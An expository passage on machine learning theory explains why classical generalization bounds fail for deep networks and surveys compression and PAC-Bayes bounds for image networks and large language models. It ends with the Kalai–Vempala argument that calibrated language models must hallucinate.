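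McCoy, Min and Linzen found an even wider spread in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, which first appeared in 2019. They trained 100 copies of a language model, BERT, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the final layer. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs in which the subject and object change places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

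A model that only checks whether two sentences share the same words does well on the standard data, because such pairs usually imply each other there. A model that takes account of grammar also does well. The training loss is nearly the same for both rules, and which one a run learns depends on chance. The two filters that agree on mail drawn from D and disagree elsewhere pose the same problem, and no bound on the generalization gap under D addresses it.

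In *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), Keller Jordan found that much of the variation in test scores between runs comes from the limited size of the test set. Standard image classifiers from different runs differ very little in average accuracy on the distribution from which the test set is drawn. *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal and colleagues, compares 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes, and found that training mostly followed a very consistent course, with a few outliers. Both studies mainly measured performance on standard benchmarks and the course of training, so they do not conflict with McCoy and colleagues' result, which appeared only on sentences chosen to separate the two rules.

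In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis studied when such splits occur. They trained small language models on grammatical tasks that either a rule about word order or a rule about sentence structure could solve, and varied the mixture of training sentences. Runs disagreed most when the data had intermediate diversity and complexity. This suggests that adding examples on which the competing rules give different answers could reduce the disagreement, but a developer has to know, or guess, what those rules are.

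These experiments vary the seed while keeping the data fixed. Replicability concerns changes in the data under a fixed seed, so a replicable learner could still return a different model for every seed. A developer who relies on output stability has to fix the seed in advance and test the model that seed produces, because good stress-test results for one seed do not carry over to another.

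## Neural networks that can fit random labels

The stability bounds for gradient descent are vacuous for large networks, even those that do well on fresh data. A better proof might give a useful bound, but an experiment showed that two kinds of proof cannot. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels on a set of photographs with random ones, then trained standard image classifiers on them. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly.

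### The experiment

CIFAR10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained four networks on it, each with between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. They then gave every training image a random label and trained again with the same settings. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the usual regularization switched off:

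| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks trained on random labels learned nothing that carries over to new images, since guessing would also get 10 per cent right. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels and got 0.11 per cent of the test images right. When trained on the true labels, it got 59.8 per cent of the test images right.

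Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted the training set when random noise replaced the photographs. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So a network can learn from the correct labels and memorize the wrong ones in the same training run.

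A short construction in the paper shows why memorizing is possible. It scores the n training images along a direction chosen so that no two scores are equal. The network has n hidden units, each of which outputs the amount by which the score exceeds that unit's cut-off, or zero if it doesn't. There is one cut-off just below each score, so the image with the lowest score activates one unit, the next image two, and so on. The output weights can then be set in the same order, each fitting one more image without changing the outputs for the earlier ones. With d numbers per image, this takes 2n + d weights, or 102,352 for CIFAR10 as Zhang and colleagues cropped it. Their networks have more than ten times as many weights, though in a different arrangement.

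Regularization doesn't explain the good test results either. The small Inception network scored 86.03 per cent on the test images with weight decay as the only regularizer, and 85.75 per cent without it. It could still fit the random labels with weight decay on, though AlexNet could not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalization gap.

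### Two kinds of bound that cannot work

If a distribution-free bound on the gap between training and test error depends only on the hypothesis class and the sample size, it has the same value for true and random labels. The gap is 90 percentage points with random labels, so the bound must be at least 90 points for the true labels too.

Uniform convergence over the whole class still fails when the bound is restricted to real photographs with correct labels. If the 50,000 images are split in half, a network that can fit any labelling can be right on every image in one half and wrong on every image in the other. Its empirical risks on the two halves are then 0 and 1, so the gap between its population risk and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used the same comparison of two samples to get an upper bound on this gap, but here it gives a lower bound.

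Uniform convergence would still hold with enough data, because a network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension. But if the network can fit every labelling of 50,000 images with two labels, its VC dimension d is at least 50,000. The sample size in the fundamental theorem is proportional to d/ε², so an error margin ε of 5 percentage points requires at least 20 million images, ignoring constant factors. The problem is therefore learnable, but that doesn't explain why the network succeeds with 50,000 images. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, classification needs uniform convergence for learnability, which covers all distributions. A particular algorithm can still do well on a particular distribution without it.

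Uniform stability fails for a similar reason, because it has to hold for every sample, including randomly labelled ones. A network trained with a given image gets its random label right, while a network trained without that image has a one in ten chance of doing so. Replacing one example therefore changes the expected loss on it by about 0.9, so γ is at least about 0.9 for this training program, whatever labels the developer uses.

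This argument doesn't rule out weaker forms of stability that depend on the data distribution, but they are hard to prove. When a network fits its training set perfectly, leaving out an image raises the loss on that image, on average, by exactly the population risk, so proving stability is the same task as proving a low error rate.

### Only the hypotheses that training produces

A natural reply is that the bound should cover only the networks that training returns, since SGD on real photographs never returns most of the strange networks in the class. After 2016, many researchers tried to prove such bounds, usually by limiting the size of the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that this approach has a basic limit.

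They first trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits, using training sets of different sizes and updating the weights after every image. The test error fell in proportion to 1/m^0.43, where m is the number of training images, while two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error falls by a factor of 2.7 and the bounds rise by a factor of nearly 5. The bounds grow because the weights end up farther from their starting values when there are more examples to fit. The bounds behaved better with larger batches of images per update.

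They then constructed a linear classifier for which they could prove the failure. Each input has two parts. The first is x₁ = 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second, x₂, is noise: D independent normal numbers with variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32. The classifier answers with the sign of

h(x) = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂,

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. All weights start at zero, and each training example adds y times the input to them. After m examples,

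w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = the sum of y · x₂ over the training sample.

The first part of the weights points in exactly the right direction, and the second is a sum of the noise in the training sample. Take m = 10,000 and D = 10 million. Multiplying the output by the correct label makes it positive when the answer is right:

| Input | Contribution of w₁ | Contribution of w₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4, correct |
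| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36, correct |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28, wrong |

The classifier gets only about 0.004 per cent of fresh examples wrong, because their noise has almost nothing in common with the noise in the training sample S. But it gets every example wrong in S′, which is S with the noise in every example reversed.

Normal noise is equally likely to point in either direction, so S′ is as probable a training sample as S. Training on S′ would have produced a different classifier, h′, with the same tiny error rate on fresh examples. But h′ gets all of S wrong, because S is S′ with its noise reversed. Any class that contains the classifiers training typically produces must include h′. Its empirical risk on S is 1 and its population risk is almost 0, whereas uniform convergence requires the two to be close.

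Excluding a small share δ of samples from the bound doesn't help here, because if δ is at most a quarter, then with probability at least one half neither S nor S′ is excluded. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that if D is large enough for the error rate to be at most ε, even the tightest uniform convergence bound over the learned classifiers is at least 1 − ε, although every classifier in the class has an error rate of at most ε.

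Nagarajan and Kolter's second example is a neural network with 100,000 hidden units that classifies points in 1,000 dimensions by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.1, and the points are drawn evenly from them. They trained the network with SGD on m points, with m between about 4,000 and 65,000, and the test error fell roughly like 1/√m. To build S′, they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. S′ is again as probable a sample as the original, and the network misclassified every point in it.

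The network's boundary runs between the spheres in most places but bulges around each training point, far enough to misclassify the nearest point on the other sphere. That point is only 0.1 away, while random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions are typically about 1.4 apart, so fresh test points almost never land in a bulge. In this experiment the failure on S′ was measured on trained networks, not proved for SGD, but it shows that the effect does not depend on built-in noise coordinates.

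This network has a low error rate, so random testing would rarely find an input it gets wrong, but someone who has the training data can write down tens of thousands of them. The linear classifiers trained on S and S′ also disagree on every example in both samples, so output stability fails even though both classifiers are nearly perfect on average.

Uniform convergence fails here in the harmless direction, since h′ has high error on S but low error on new data. A learner is misled only when a bad hypothesis has low error on the sample, so one-sided uniform convergence would be enough. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing proof techniques bound both directions, and they show that even bounds usually presented as one-sided have the same problem. They also say that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularization.

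### A substitute for the learned network

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the learned hypothesis in examples like these, but apply it to a nearby substitute. If ĥ is the learned hypothesis and Q the substitute, the expected generalization gap of ĥ is the sum of the expected values of three terms:

[ F(ĥ) − F(Q) ] + [ F(Q) − Fₛ(Q) ] + [ Fₛ(Q) − Fₛ(ĥ) ].

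Uniform convergence over the possible substitutes bounds the middle term. The other two terms compare ĥ with Q, one on new data and one on the training sample, and need a separate argument.

In the linear example, one could set w₂ to zero. This substitute makes no errors, so the first term is the entire error rate of ĥ. Bounding that term requires the direct calculation with the noise, and uniform convergence contributes almost nothing. Nagarajan and Kolter had already noted that a bound for this simplified classifier does not explain why the original works.

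Negrea and colleagues give a better substitute for a related example. The inputs are strings of 40 bits, and the label depends on whether at most half of the bits are ones. The learner returns a rule that is correct except on the exact opposite of each training string, which it gets wrong unless that opposite is also in the training sample. With 10,000 training strings out of about a trillion possible, the rule's error rate is below 1 in 100 million. But it gets nearly every string wrong in a sample made up of these opposites, so uniform convergence fails as before.

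For every prediction, the substitute replaces the first k bits of each training string with new random ones. On average over samples, its population risk equals that of the original, so the first term is zero. It now errs on the opposite of a training string only if the random bits match, which has a probability of about 1 in 2ᵏ. Uniform convergence therefore holds for the substitutes once k is large enough. With k = 30, the theorem bounds the expected gap at about 0.005 per cent. Replacing all 40 bits would make the substitute the same for every sample, so the middle term would be zero and the equation would only restate what it was supposed to explain.

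They also apply the method to linear regression with more weights than examples, where the learner returns the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the noisy data exactly. The substitute is the set of weights the learner would have found if the data had no noise. Under certain conditions on the inputs, uniform convergence holds for these substitutes and the learner's risk approaches the best possible. However, the third term approaches the variance of the noise rather than zero, because only the learned hypothesis fits the noise.

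No proof can avoid such a remainder. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why this is so for classification. If the best possible rule misclassifies 10 per cent of new examples because the labels are noisy, a rule that fits the training data perfectly has a generalization gap of at least 10 percentage points, however large the sample. Negrea and colleagues say that their method divides generalization into a part that uniform convergence explains and a part that it does not. The regression substitute also depends on the noise-free answers, which no developer has. The method can therefore help to prove theorems about a learner, but it does not give developers a number they can compute for a trained model.

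### Measures that a developer could compute

A developer would like to compute, from a trained network and its training data, a number that is larger when the generalization gap is larger. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 candidates taken from theoretical bounds and earlier experiments. They trained over 10,000 image networks, systematically varying the training settings. Some measures surprisingly failed, and others looked promising.

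Later tests were less encouraging. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested whether 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues work under all conditions rather than on average. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change under at least one set of conditions, though some were fairly reliable in 90 per cent of the conditions on one of the two image collections. *Position* (2025) argued that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile.

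Gastpar and colleagues proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) that, without assumptions about the learning algorithm or the distribution, no bound for such large models can be close to the true error in all cases.

Suppose a network fits 50,000 labelled images perfectly. In one case, its answers are also correct for all other images, so its error rate is 0. In a second case, the 50,000 labels are the same but the labels of all other images are random, so its error rate is about 90 per cent. Any formula that uses only the training data and the network gives the same number in both cases. To be a valid upper limit in the second case, that number must be at least about 90 per cent, which is about 90 points too high in the first. A held-out test can distinguish the two cases because it uses fresh labels. Without fresh labels, a formula can give a tighter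 limit only by assuming something that makes the second case unlikely.

### Does the theory need something new?

*Deep learning* (2021), a review by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, suggests that "a fundamentally new principle appears to be at work". Wilson (2025) disagrees in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, arguing that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. In his view, the mistake was to judge a hypothesis class by its size. A developer can combine an enormous class with a *soft inductive bias*, which is a preference for some hypotheses over others that rules none out.

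His simplest example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that increases with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the learner returns a line, and it uses the higher powers only if it can't fit the data without them. In Wilson's tests with degree 15, this learner did at least as well as both a polynomial of degree 2 and an unpenalized one of degree 15, on three problems and at every sample size. A polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty could also fit pure noise. Wilson also reproduced the CIFAR10 results with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that favours smooth functions, so the ability to fit random labels is not peculiar to neural networks. The Gaussian process fitted noisy labels perfectly and still did reasonably well on test images.

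The theorem behind his position is decades old. Before seeing the data, give each hypothesis a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

F(h) ≤ Fₛ(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

This is the union bound with unequal shares, like the weights in structural risk minimization. If hypotheses that compress to a smaller file get a larger weight P(h), ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.7 times the number of bits in the compressed file. *PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to a distribution over hypotheses. Wilson reports that bounds of these types have given non-vacuous guarantees for models with billions of parameters.

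The strongest point in Wilson's favour is that this bound can give very different margins for Zhang and colleagues' two runs. With 50,000 images, a network that compresses to one kilobyte has a margin of about 24 points. If a network fits 50,000 random labels in ten classes, anyone with the images can recover the labels from it, so it almost always takes at least 166,000 bits to describe. Its margin is about 107 points, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels.

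The bound is weaker when a network memorizes some wrong labels but still performs well on new data. Suppose there are two classes and a random 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A network that fits them all must record which ones are wrong, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. The total grows in proportion to m, so the margin stays at 40 points or more however much data there is, even if the true error rate is close to 10 per cent. Nagarajan and Kolter's result also covers bounds that give a different value for each hypothesis, so weighting the hypotheses does not help in their examples.

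Sterkenburg and colleagues object, more philosophically, that the classical guarantee rests on the simplicity of a class, while the newer explanations call a single hypothesis simple. They know of no theorem that connects this second kind of simplicity to a small gap. The weighted bound is valid for any weights, but it is tight only if some heavily weighted hypothesis fits the data. Whether one does depends on the data, and the bound does not explain it.

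A function's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give an example with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, so that 19 counts as 0. Three observations show that a function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function x fits these observations, and so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which sends 0 to 9. Each belongs to a class of 361 functions, so class size is no reason to prefer the first. One can also design a language in which the second has the shorter description.

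Zhang and colleagues had already found a case in which the less simple model, judged by the length of its weight vector, had the lower test error. When SGD starts from zero and fits a linear model to the data exactly, it finds the exact fit with the shortest weight vector. This is a soft preference of the kind Wilson describes. On handwritten digits, such a solution had a length of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 per cent. Encoding the images differently raised the length to 390 and lowered the error to 0.6 per cent.

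Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to fill the gap. Perhaps the world is simple, but they find this too general to explain much. Perhaps people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Or perhaps the preference suits only some domains. They cite work by Teney and colleagues (2025), who found that the usual preference of networks for simple functions is nearly ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables of data. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly argue that a soft preference over a universal class removes the risk of leaving out every good hypothesis, but prevents overfitting only if the preference happens to suit the task. (They go on to argue for a universal preference based on short programs.)

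The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what counts as an explanation. Wilson's position is more useful to a developer who has already trained a network. If the network compresses well enough to give a small bound, the bound is valid for data from the same distribution, and the developer doesn't need to know why the data allowed that compression. But Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the developer cannot use this approach to predict whether a network will do well on a new kind of data, because that depends on whether the network's inductive bias suits those data.

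## Language models with proven bounds on their error

If a trained network compresses to a small enough file, its developer can prove a numerical limit on its error. Researchers have calculated such limits for real networks since 2017, and for language models since 2023. Most of these limits are far above the measured error, and many apply only to a compressed copy of the model.

### The price of a file

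The bound behind Wilson's position works with any weights on the hypotheses that are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. File lengths supply such weights if the developer chooses a storage format before seeing any data and no complete file in that format is the beginning of another. The chance that a series of fair coin tosses, written as bits, begins with the file of a hypothesis h is 2 to the power of −C(h), where C(h) is the file's length in bits. The tosses cannot begin with two different files, because one would then be the beginning of the other, so these chances add up to at most 1 and can serve as the weights.

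With these chances as the weights, the bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

F(h) ≤ Fₛ(h) + √( (C(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The size of a model's file therefore adds about 0.6 · √(C/m) to the margin. The margin stays below 100 percentage points only if the file has fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. The bound holds however the developer found the model, so she can search as widely as she likes and compress the result afterwards.

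### PAC-Bayes bounds for digits and photographs

Storing every weight exactly is wasteful, because a trained network usually works about as well after small random changes to its weights. PAC-Bayes bounds take advantage of this. The developer fixes a probability distribution over hypotheses, the *prior* P, before seeing the data. After training she chooses a second distribution, Q, which is typically the trained weights plus random noise. The price is the *divergence* KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over hypotheses drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

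E_Q[F(h)] ≤ E_Q[Fₛ(h)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

If Q puts all its probability on one hypothesis h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), the same penalty as for a file. The more noise the network tolerates, the more Q overlaps with P and the smaller the divergence.

The proof uses a general inequality for any function φ of the hypothesis:

E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^φ].

Let φ be 2m times the squared generalization gap. For a hypothesis fixed in advance, e^φ averages at most 2√m over samples. Since P does not depend on the sample, E_P[e^φ] also averages at most 2√m, so it exceeds 2√m/δ with probability at most δ. Dividing by 2m and taking the square root gives the bound.

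In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method to prove the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. One of their networks had about 471,000 weights and learned from 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They tuned the noise on each weight to make the bound as small as possible. The divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, which is about a sixtieth of a bit per weight.

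The noisy network misclassified 2.8 per cent of the training images. With δ = 0.05 the formula adds 21.6 points, which gives an upper limit of 24.4 per cent for the error on new images. A sharper version of the theorem, which compares the two error rates by their Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of their squared difference, lowers the limit to 16.1 per cent. The network actually misclassified 3.4 per cent of new images. Both limits apply only to the noisy network, although the original network had a lower error on new images, 1.8 per cent.

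In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) compressed MobileNet, a network trained on ImageNet, to an effective size of about 350 kilobytes, or 2.2 bits per photograph. They proved that the compressed network's error rate is at most 96.5 per cent. The uncompressed network misclassifies about 30 per cent of photographs. They call their bounds "far from tight", and calculate that a network with 10 per cent training error and 30 per cent test error would have a sharp bound if it fitted into 30 kilobytes. For such a network, the file formula gives a bound of about 36 per cent.

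*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports that a better compression method had lowered the bound on ImageNet error to 40.9 per cent by 2022. But it also notes that many such bounds hold only for networks with random noise, or require the developer to compress the model first.

### The first bounds for language models

A language model predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its training loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, chooses among 50,257 tokens. Giving them all the same probability results in a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so any upper bound on the loss above that is vacuous.

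This loss has no maximum, since a model can give the right token a probability of almost zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) limits the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. If the share is a tenth, the loss cannot exceed 18.9 bits. The tokens in a document also depend on one another, so the paper treats each document as one example.

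That leaves few examples for the size of the model, since language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. To get a small enough file, Lotfi and colleagues froze GPT-2's random starting weights and trained only a much shorter list of numbers. Fixed random matrices expand this list into changes to the weights. For the version with 124 million weights, they proved that the loss on new documents is at most 12.12 bits per token. The measured loss was 10.53 bits.

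GPT-2 trained in the ordinary way has a measured loss of 4.35 bits, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 20, but its bound is a vacuous 70.76 bits. The compressed model has a guarantee, but it typically gave the right token a probability of 1 in 1,500 and often wrote ungrammatical text.

A language model can also have a non-vacuous bound without learning anything from word order. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bound on the loss in bits got worse but stayed non-vacuous.

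### Counting tokens instead of documents

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an example. It replaces Hoeffding's inequality with *Azuma's inequality*, which gives the same formula for dependent terms as long as each term averages to zero given everything before it. The loss on a token minus its expected loss in that context meets this condition.

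The bound depends on a model's compressed file size divided by the number of tokens, so with 1.2 trillion tokens the file can be much larger. Rounding the weights after ordinary training now compresses models enough, and the compressed models write fluent text.

| Model and the copy that the bound covers | Proven limit, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded | 7.61 | 15.62 |
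| GPT-2, 774 million weights, rounded | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, 2 bits each | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| The same model after training for chat | 4.54 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, 2 bits each | 6.14 | 14.97 |

The larger models have worse bounds because their files are longer while the amount of text stays the same. At 2 bits per weight, 7 billion weights take up 14 billion bits. If uniform guessing makes up a tenth of each prediction, the loss has a range of about 18 bits and the file adds 1.2 bits to the bound. With 70 billion weights, the file adds 3.6 bits.

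These figures are good enough to make uniform convergence informative. If we split δ equally among all possible settings of 7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, the margin for every such model at once is about 3.3 bits, well below the loss from guessing. Unlike the image networks of Zhang and colleagues, which could fit random labels, a model with 7 billion weights cannot memorize 1.2 trillion random tokens. Next-token prediction is therefore learnable for the bounded loss and a fixed storage size, and ERM would succeed with enough data. This does not establish that the usual training is stable, and the known stability bounds for large non-convex models are vacuous.

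The token-level result guarantees less than the document-level one. It limits the average loss over the contexts in the training text when only the next token is drawn afresh. For the context "The doctor visited the", the theorem covers other words that could have followed, but not a sentence about something else. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the result is still informative, since many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens. They also find that, across four sizes of GPT-2, an estimate of this average loss has a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. The correlation is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single model family, and it is not part of the theorem.

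Simple word statistics alone do not explain these limits. A table of which tokens follow each pair of tokens has a limit of 15.3 bits, because the table is so large. A GPT-2 model that also sees only two tokens has a limit of 9.0 bits, and one that sees 1,024 tokens has a limit of 7.6 bits.

### When the data grow with the model

Developers usually train larger models on more text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. If the number of bits per weight is also fixed, the file that stores the model has the same number of bits per training token at every model size.

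They also improve the formula. Let c be the file's size per token in nats (1 nat is 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits). The earlier bounds contain a term proportional to √c times the full range of the loss. The new bound replaces it with two terms. The first is proportional to c times the range, and the second is a multiple of √c that depends on how much the loss actually varies. At 3 bits per weight, c is about 1/9, so using c instead of √c divides the range term by about three.

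In their worked example, the gap is at most 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the limit is 3.8, while uniform guessing would give a loss of 11. They calculated bounds for the Pythia models, starting at 70 million weights, but left out the largest, with 12 billion, because it no longer worked after its weights were rounded. The limit applies to a copy of the model with 4-bit weights and some uniform guessing mixed into its predictions. Like the previous limit, it holds only for contexts from the training text.

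The bounds fall as the models grow, because larger models have losses that vary less from token to token and rounding their weights damages them less. But the two largest terms in the bound depend only on c, so they do not shrink if the number of bits per weight is fixed.

To show that these terms should shrink as well, Finzi and colleagues estimate how much information training puts into a model. They consider a sender who transmits the training text to a receiver with the same untrained model. Both train their copies on each token as it arrives, so the receiver ends up with the text and the trained model. The length of the message is the sum of the losses during training. Encoding the text with the finished model would give a shorter message, and the difference in length is roughly the information the model has absorbed. For Pythia, this information grows approximately with the square root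 of the number of weights, while the text grows in direct proportion to the number of weights.

At Pythia's sizes, this estimate gives looser limits than counting 4 bits per weight, and it would become tighter only at around 20 to 30 billion weights. The title's "provably" needs some care, because the theorem proves an upper limit on the gap, but the limit's decline with size depends on patterns that the researchers measured and extrapolated.

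Other researchers derive bounds that don't depend on the size of the weights' description. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead counts the features that are active inside a model, and obtains limits of 14.84 bits for the smallest GPT-2 and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 for guessing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the choice of a prompt for a fixed model. With only 100 examples, even a prompt of twenty tokens at 15.6 bits each adds about 105 percentage points to the error limit, so the paper's aim is to find priors that describe sensible prompts in fewer bits.

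*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a bound by Zakerinia and colleagues for several models trained on related tasks. The file stores the models' common part only once, and the formula divides by the total number of examples from all the tasks.

### What a low next-token loss leaves open

Lotfi and colleagues print a sample of the rounded GPT-2's text to show that the model writes well. The sample describes a study of omega-3 fatty acids and quotes a researcher from the "Duke Center for Bioethomics and Bioengineering". The passage is fluent, but the centre appears to be invented. The loss measures the probability the model assigns to text that people wrote, not whether the model's own statements are true.

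Further training also produces a new hypothesis with a new file, so the old limit no longer applies. The developer can calculate another one, as for the chat version of LLaMA2 in the table, but it still covers only the prediction of ordinary text, not how well the chat model answers questions or whether it refuses dangerous requests.

When a model writes an answer, each new token depends on the ones it has already written. An early mistake can lead to a context that no person would have produced, and the theorem does not cover such contexts. Even on human text, a margin of 1 bit per token adds up to 500 bits over a passage of 500 tokens. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from single tokens to whole sequences still needs explaining, and suggest that it may be more useful to bound the quality of generated text.

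Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove bounds on a language model's error for tasks where a program can check the answer. They further train Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Before the model writes an answer, a program draws all the random numbers it will use, so the answer is a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model. The file bound then applies to the share of correct answers, including the text the model writes before reaching them.

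The file only has to describe the change from the original model. Zhu and colleagues first train a strong teacher, then train a student to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and round each of those numbers to one of five values. Their formula implies that the mathematics student's file is well under a kilobyte. The student's guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The student keeps 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy, but the teacher has no useful bound.

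This is the most practical of the bounds, but it assumes that the original model, which acts as the prior, does not depend on the training problems. Many of those problems come from collections that were public before Qwen3.5 existed. If the original model had already learned some of the answers, the file of changes would be too small to account for everything the student had memorized, and the theorem would not apply as stated.

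### Why some models must state falsehoods

The results so far are upper limits on error. Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower limit in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), where to *hallucinate* is to state a plausible falsehood. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, gives a more general argument that derives errors in writing from errors in the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones.

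Let V be the set of true statements a model might plausibly make, and E the set of plausible false ones. The training text comes from a distribution D that contains only true statements. The model g gives each statement a probability, and g(E) is the chance that it states a falsehood. Now consider a quiz in which half the statements come from D and the other half are picked evenly from E. The model takes the quiz by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. The theorem is

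g(E) ≥ 2 · (error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − κ,

where κ is the difference between the total probabilities that g and D give to the rejected statements. A small κ means that the model is *calibrated* in this one respect.

The proof uses the fact that twice the quiz error equals the share of false statements that the model accepts plus the share of D that it rejects.

- Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|E| under g. The first share is therefore at most the probability that g gives to accepted falsehoods.
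- The second share is at most κ plus the probability that g gives to all rejected statements. Some of these are false. The true ones have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E|.

Accepted and rejected falsehoods together make up g(E), which gives the inequality.

The same argument works for questions with separate sets of right and wrong answers. For example, a person's birthday has 365 possible dates. If the training text never mentions the birthday and all dates are equally likely, every way of accepting or rejecting dates has an expected quiz error of exactly one half. The model's expected rate of false birthdays is therefore at least the share of D that concerns people whose birthdays are absent from that text, minus both 1/364 and κ.

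A developer can use the training text to estimate the chance that the next birthday mentioned will be new. The estimate is the share of birthday mentions that occur only once, because removing such a mention would make that birthday unseen. The same leave-one-out reasoning applies to nearest-neighbour rules. If 20 per cent of birthday mentions occur only once, a calibrated model should therefore get about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

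The assumption that the training text is free of errors is unrealistic but fairly harmless, since errors would probably make the model worse. The assumption that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths matters more. For a yes-or-no question, |V|/|E| is 1 and the theorem gives no useful bound. The argument from single mentions also requires facts without a pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, because a model can work out something like a sum without having seen it before.

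The main objection is that a model can avoid errors by being miscalibrated. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. It is consistent with the theorem because it gives "I don't know" far more probability than D does, which makes its κ large. The theorem therefore does not show that hallucination is unavoidable in a finished product, and Kalai and colleagues make this point themselves. They defend the assumption that κ is small for models fresh from next-token training. If κ were large, scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down would lower the loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Later training often changes the calibration.

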